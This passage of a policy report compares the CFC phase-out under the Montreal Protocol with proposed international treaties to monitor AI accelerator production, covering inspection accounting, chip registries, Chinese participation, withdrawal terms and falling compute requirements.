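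American regulation gave DuPont another reason to support a treaty. The United States ended the use of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, but European governments did not follow. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers consequently lost an estimated 20% of the world market and were left with too many factories, which kept prices low for years. By 1986 EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, and DuPont expected strict new rules at home. A treaty would be milder than those rules and would also bind its European competitors.

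Those competitors took longer to accept limits, partly because they suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in replacement chemicals. France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Unlike the private producers, it was mostly state-owned, through its parent, the oil company Elf Aquitaine. In this case at least, state ownership did not make it easier to bring a producer into the agreement.

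DuPont had known of possible replacements for CFCs since the late 1970s, after spending about $70 million on research. They were either too toxic or too expensive, and nobody would buy them while CFCs were cheap. The company expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times the price of common CFCs. Customers could afford this if everyone had to switch, because CFCs were a tiny part of the cost of most products. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFC, a replacement at ten times the price would add $9 to the refrigerator's cost.

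The replacements were also hard to make, so DuPont could expect fewer competitors and higher profits. Limits would raise the price of the remaining CFCs as well. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes a DuPont manager who said that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Congress later taxed CFCs to recover some of the extra income from higher CFC prices.

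The CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, according to *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998), so the popular explanation that DuPont wanted a ban because its patents were running out is wrong.

Historians disagree about how much weight to give the other reasons. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's pursuit of its economic interests shaped the treaty, along with the ozone hole and the threat of American rules. Falkner concentrates on the years after 1987 and describes a different kind of corporate influence. Governments never seriously considered developing replacements themselves, so they had to rely on companies to tell them how quickly CFCs could be phased out. He also gives more credit to the industries that used CFCs. Electronics companies, for example, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, which cost DuPont the most profitable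 part of its remaining CFC business. Greenpeace's hostile case study *Du Pont* accuses the company of campaigning against effective controls even after governments had signed the protocol. Heckert's letter supports that accusation, at least for the period up to March 1988.

Commercial advantage alone can't explain the timing. DuPont knew of the replacement chemicals in the early 1980s, but it stopped funding the research when the pressure for regulation faded. It resumed in 1986, after the ozone hole had made new rules likely. Regulation made the replacements a good business, and that prospect made DuPont less hostile to the rules.

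### The illegal CFC-11 that scientists found in the air

By 2010 every member was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses, and countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006. Scientists can check such reports without entering a factory, because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere and breaks down slowly, at a fairly predictable rate:

emissions = change in atmospheric amount + (atmospheric amount ÷ lifetime)

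Suppose the atmosphere holds 5.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 and the gas lasts 57.5 years on average. About 94,000 tonnes then break down each year. If measurements show that the total fell by only 27,000 tonnes in a year, someone must have released 67,000 tonnes.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. It estimates that emissions rose by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, from 54,000 ± 3,000 in 2002–2012 to 67,000 ± 3,000 in 2014–2016. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of that increase.

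Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it. Old foam still held well over a million tonnes of the gas, but leaks from it could have explained the emissions only if the share escaping each year had doubled in 15 years. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by half, which pointed to a source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air from eastern Asia that carried other industrial gases began to carry extra CFC-11 after 2012.

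In 2019, researchers narrowed the search by combining measurements from two stations closer to the source, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, with computer models of the wind. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, written by some of these researchers, reports that emissions from eastern China, mainly Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces, were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before 2013, give or take about 3,000 tonnes. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, notes in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* that this was 40–60% or more of the global increase. Its investigators had found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 in China's foam industry the year before. Nobody located the rest of the increase, partly because large areas of the world had no suitable stations.

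The Chinese government then cracked down on production, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes, close to their level before the breach. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level.

The estimated size of the breach depends heavily on how long CFC-11 is assumed to last in the air. With a lifetime of 52 years instead of 57.5, the example above would give emissions of about 77,000 tonnes. Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues conclude in *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (2021) that the usual lifetimes are probably too long. They estimate unexpected CFC-11 emissions of 23,200 tonnes a year in 2014–2016. Their figure covers all emissions that known stocks can't explain, whereas Montzka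 and colleagues measured a rise above an earlier average.

Measurements also track emissions, not production. Insulating foam releases its gas over decades, so the factories must have made considerably more CFC-11 than scientists detected at the time. Scientists also published their finding more than five years after the increase began.

Despite the breach, the treaty has greatly reduced CFC pollution. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese emissions of another major CFC have kept falling. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) attributes the hole's size to unusual weather and reports that researchers still expect recovery by the 2070s.

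A legal exemption may now matter more than illegal production. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that the protocol doesn't limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. The researchers project that 3.6% will escape over the rest of the century. That could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

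### What is different about AI accelerators

Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that conditions would be less favourable for climate policy, because the costs of preventing climate change would be concentrated and the benefits widely spread. Limiting accelerators would also cost a few companies heavily. People who bought CFCs wanted cold food or foam, and other chemicals could provide these while harming the ozone layer much less. An accelerator's danger comes from the same computing power that customers pay for, so an equally fast replacement would carry the same risk. Nvidia could profit from a rule that required safer features, such as location verification, but no replacement product would make up for a limit on total computing power.

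AI chipmakers also have far more to lose than CFC producers did. DuPont gave up a barely profitable product in an industry worth about a billion dollars a year, with expected growth of several per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American accelerator designers spent about 50 times that amount on components alone in 2025, and that their spending had more than doubled in a year. China agreed to close its CFC factories in return for $150 million, which would mean little to a chipmaker.

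Ozone loss threatened every country, and no government gained military power by making more CFCs than its rivals. The United States restricts accelerators partly to stay ahead of China, and China supports Huawei partly to escape those restrictions. If both agreed to a limit, each would worry that the other might gain an advantage by cheating. Trade penalties like the protocol's would also be less effective against a country that could make its own chips.

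Air monitoring would not reveal cheating on accelerator production either. Chip factories release some fluorinated gases from etching and cleaning, but factories that make phone chips and display screens release them too, and filters destroy much of the gas. Inspectors could not count accelerators by measuring these gases from outside, so they would need access to the factories or their records.

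## Proposals for international control of chip production

Researchers have drafted several international agreements under which inspectors would monitor chip production, mostly to stop anyone from developing dangerous AI systems. No government has adopted one, and nobody has tested the monitoring in a working chip plant.

### Three designs

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would extend the export controls that the United States and its allies already apply. A new International AI Agency would set safety and security rules for training advanced AI and check which countries followed them. Members would sell large quantities of the best accelerators only to countries that passed. Belfield thinks the agreement needs only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because their companies dominate production. Buyers would have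 a reason to comply, since accelerators go out of date too quickly for a country to rely on a stockpile.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects human extinction if anyone uses today's methods to build AI far more capable than people. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a limit that at least 50 existing models exceed. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body would monitor accelerators from the first factory until they are installed in an approved data centre. Plants it could not monitor would have to stop making accelerators, and the council could cap the world's annual output.

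Taiwan's status would complicate a treaty that China helps to run. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for TSMC's factories.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight earlier proposals and combines their measures into one scheme. Inspectors would follow every new accelerator from the factory to a controlled data centre, and member countries would normally refuse to send chips or chipmaking machines outside the scheme. Plants whose output inspectors couldn't follow would stop production, a measure taken from Scher and colleagues. The paper considers only whether the scheme is technically possible and doesn't specify which countries would have to join.

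| Design | Who would have to agree | Effect on production |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Continues, with exports only to approved countries |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China first, then nearly every other country, with a special arrangement for Taiwan | Continues under inspection, with a possible cap; stops where inspection fails |
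| Koopmanschap and Barten | Not specified, but in practice every government with a relevant plant | Continues if inspectors can follow the chips; otherwise stops |

The paper proposing the treaty concedes that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign it. It cites arms-control precedents for almost every article, but accepts that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to a measure, not that the measure would work for AI.

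### Counting chips from the plant to the data centre

Under the draft treaty, monitoring would begin with a list of the plants that make processor dies and HBM, and those that test, package and assemble the products. The list of processor plants would be short because most AI chips come from TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes, which Scher and colleagues believe only two or three plants can run.

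Inspectors would also have to check that the list of plants was complete. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret factory for frontier chips is unrealistic today because it would be too large and complex. They are probably right about a factory like TSMC's. A known factory with a false description is a more likely problem, and outsiders already struggle to find out who owns some of the plants that work for Huawei.

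Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could wait outside certain factories and weigh or x-ray any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Such inspections would work badly for accelerators, which fit in a suitcase, so inspectors would have to compare records from one stage of production with those from the next.

Suppose an imaginary foundry, its packaging plant and its memory suppliers declare these quantities for three months:

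| Record | Declared quantity |
|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 10,000 |
| Dies on them, at 60 per wafer | 600,000 |
| Working dies, at a 70% yield | 420,000 |
| Packages started, at two dies each | 210,000 |
| HBM stacks delivered, at eight per package | 1,680,000 |
| Working accelerators, at a 95% packaging yield | 199,500 |

If data centres, warehouses and lorries held only 194,500 of these accelerators, 5,000 would be missing. A register of serial numbers would show which ones were missing and who had them last.

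A false yield is harder to find. If 75% of the dies really worked and the foundry reported 70%, it would have

600,000 × (0.75 − 0.70) = 30,000 extra dies

or enough for 15,000 packages and 14,250 working accelerators. The foundry's accounts would still balance, because it would have recorded the extra dies as scrap. If each accelerator were as fast as an H100, the hidden ones could complete a training run at the treaty's limit in about 20 hours. Yields often vary by five percentage points for innocent reasons, so inspectors could easily miss a theft of this size.

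Memory records provide a second check. The hidden accelerators would need 15,000 × 8 = 120,000 HBM stacks that no declared package used. A memory maker could hide that many by misreporting its yield, which is also uncertain. If it started 2.4 million stacks and reported that 70% worked when 75% did, it would have exactly 120,000 to spare. But then the foundry and a memory maker, probably in different countries, would both have to lie. Using old stocks is a simpler way around the check. Epoch AI thinks Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, about 58 times as many as the hidden accelerators would need.

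Inspectors could rely less on reported yields if they also counted failed dies. The draft treaty treats a broken AI chip as a working one until officials have certified its destruction. If the same rule applied to failed dies, the foundry would have to show inspectors 180,000 of them, and inspectors could retest a sample to check that they had failed. The treaty leaves its monitoring methods to unwritten annexes.

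The Sophgo case shows why the accounts must also track dies after they leave the foundry. TSMC's records would have balanced because it sold the dies openly to Sophgo. The gap would have appeared only when Sophgo could not account for them. Belfield suggests that a registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. This would be quick to set up, but it would not allow the comparisons above without reports from memory makers and independent packaging companies. The quarterly reports that foundries already send to BIS have the same limitation.

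Each accelerator would get an identity in the register after production. Under the draft treaty, members must declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, including its chips' serial numbers where available, and update the list at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Belfield would make the last recorded holder responsible for any chip that disappeared, so each company would have a reason to check the next company to receive its chips.

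He also expects random audits to be enough to catch diversion. If a share f of the registered chips is missing from a site, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, checking a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of revealing a loss if 200 were missing, but only a 14% chance if 10 were missing. Such audits should therefore catch large thefts from known sites, but they would not find the 14,250 accelerators in the example above, which never entered the register.

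### Keeping the industry concentrated

Chip production gets harder to control as more plants become able to make accelerators, so Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments should deliberately keep the supply chain concentrated. They may not want to restrain AI today, but if they later change their minds, they will need to know where new chips go. He would use export controls on chipmaking machines to slow the spread of chipmaking, which he considers difficult to reverse. At a minimum, he says, governments should let the machines go only to countries that would probably accept inspections later.

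Barnett also helped write the treaty by Scher and colleagues, so his support for production monitoring isn't an independent judgement. He believes his recommendations would cost relatively little today, but he doesn't estimate the cost of concentrated production. An earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan could stop most of the world's accelerator production. The United States and Japan are spending billions on Intel, Rapidus and TSMC's Arizona factories, partly to reduce this risk.

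These policies conflict less than they seem to. Inspectors need a manageable number of plants in countries that will admit them, but the plants need not all be on one island. If three equal plants in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan replaced a single one, inspectors would have three sites to visit, and a disaster at one would stop a third of production instead of all of it. Barnett's minimum rule would allow this. It would mainly stop sales of machines to China and other countries whose cooperation is doubtful, as existing export controls already try to do.

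Competition between chipmakers need not make monitoring much harder. If Samsung or Intel took a third of TSMC's accelerator orders, designers could bargain for lower prices, and inspectors would have only a few more well-known factories to visit. Three companies already compete over HBM, and its production is still easy to locate. Ease of monitoring is therefore a reason to limit the number of countries with advanced plants, but not to protect any company's market share.

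A cap on output would protect existing companies by raising the price of accelerators and letting whoever held the production quotas keep the extra profit, as happened with CFCs until Congress taxed them. Barnett also wants governments to limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large cloud providers instead. Fewer data centres would be easier to track, but the largest technology companies would gain still more control over who can use AI. Barnett himself warns that powerful AI companies will lobby against restraint.

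Governments that control a bottleneck can also use it for purposes unrelated to safety. The United States has demanded a share of Nvidia's revenue in return for export licences, and Taiwan briefly restricted chip exports in a dispute over the location of an office. An agreement that kept the bottleneck in place would leave governments tempted to use it in these ways.

Countries without a chip industry would have the most reason to object. Belfield accepts that his agreement could seem as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that big buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He replies that it would at least give countries a way to earn access to chips, which the current controls on China don't offer.

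The treaty by Scher and colleagues puts more pressure on countries that refuse to join. They would normally get no accelerators, and would need permission to import any other chip of the 28-nanometre generation or newer, including those for cars and household devices. Members would get accelerators for approved uses, but not an equal right to make them. Every sale of machines for making AI chips, even within one country, would need the Executive Council's consent. Either Washington or Beijing could block India's first advanced foundry even if India had signed the treaty. The rule would also bind the leaders, since TSMC would need China's agreement to equip another accelerator plant in Arizona.

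Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty contains powers a government could abuse. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligent system controlled by fewer than a dozen people. Someone who doubts that such a system is likely soon would have little reason to give two governments a veto over the world's chip industry.

### Chips that already exist

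Even perfect monitoring of new production would miss the accelerators already in use. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to a company. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to reduce the unexplained number to around a million. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings, so many chips with a known owner still had no known location.

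According to a single study, satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s because it needs distinctive cooling equipment, though an owner who tried to hide the building might succeed. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

The draft treaty gives members 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and move it to a declared site. According to its appendix, however, the smallest of these clusters are expected to take until the second year. Scher and colleagues still insist on the search because a secret training run depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the world's total.

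The number of unregistered accelerators would fall over time, since accelerators typically last only a few years and all their replacements would be registered. But the negotiations would give everyone a reason to stockpile them before a treaty took effect, as Barnett warns. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM and lithography machines before the controls on each, and a world treaty would take far longer to negotiate than either set of controls did.

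### Chinese factories and commercial secrets

When Belfield proposed his agreement in 2024, he thought China was years or decades away from making its own advanced chips. Huawei now makes accelerators in large numbers. The five allied governments in the agreement could still slow Chinese production by withholding memory and chipmaking machines, but they would have no authority to count the chips or decide who received them.

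Bringing China in would solve that problem in theory. Inspectors would visit SMIC, CXMT and Huawei's plants as well as TSMC's, and a plant that refused would have to stop making AI chips. But the treaty restricts research on better ways to make AI chips, which could leave SMIC permanently behind TSMC, and the United States could veto any new machines for Chinese accelerator plants. Beijing has spent heavily for over a decade to escape this kind of dependence. It would probably accept only if it feared advanced AI more than it wanted to catch up, and if it believed the United States had really stopped too.

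The inspections would also reveal valuable information about chipmakers. Production accounting requires their yields, which show their costs and how well their processes work. The treaty promises to protect commercial secrets, in language close to the IAEA's, but another clause requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Read literally, that clause would give TSMC's yields to China, which funds SMIC, and SMIC's yields to the United States, which is trying to contain SMIC.

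In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against less intrusive inspections, under the Biological Weapons Convention, because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield would limit data-centre inspections to randomly chosen chips or racks, which would protect most of what a cloud company wants to hide. Foundry inspections can't be limited in the same way, because inspectors need the yield itself. A technical body that reported only whether the accounts balanced might satisfy the companies, but the two governments would then have to trust it.

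### Leaving the treaty

Any member of the treaty could leave after 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its machines for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty with such strict terms for leaving, and they acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

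If a country kept its chips, other members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. These threats might deter a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States dismantling Intel's factories because it had left the treaty, or China bombing them if the United States refused. The proposal also mentions safeguards that are not in the draft treaty, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either would be more believable than a military threat, but engineers have yet to build a version of either that could withstand a determined government.

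Belfield's agreement would be easier to leave. Its small number of members makes it easier to reach, but almost any of them could break it by withdrawing. If South Korea withdrew, for example, excluded countries could again buy most of the world's HBM.

### When training needs fewer chips

The fall in the computing power needed to train a given model would weaken any of these agreements. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement falls to a third each year, and Barnett cites estimates of the yearly improvement ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 accelerators today and training time stays the same, a 3-fold yearly improvement would reduce that number to 16, the treaty's limit for undeclared clusters, in almost six years. A 60-fold improvement would do so in about 19 months. Governments would have some time to adjust their limits at the slower rate,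 but at the faster rate the treaty could become obsolete before inspectors had finished registering the old chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searches for hidden data centres would fail first, because small ones look like ordinary buildings. Monitoring chip production should work for longer, since inspectors can track chips from the factory even if a dangerous model needs only a few.

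To slow the decline, the treaty also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for officials to interview. But algorithms are much easier to hide than factories, and Barnett notes that a state unwilling to open its military data centres would probably not open a secret research programme either. Rules for human researchers would also be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

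If people could train dangerous AI on gaming computers, governments could no longer limit controls to accelerators. Belfield calls his proposal narrow because the best AI chips are less than 1% of those made on the most advanced processes. Extending the register to the rest would mean tracking devices that ordinary households own. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would be wrong.
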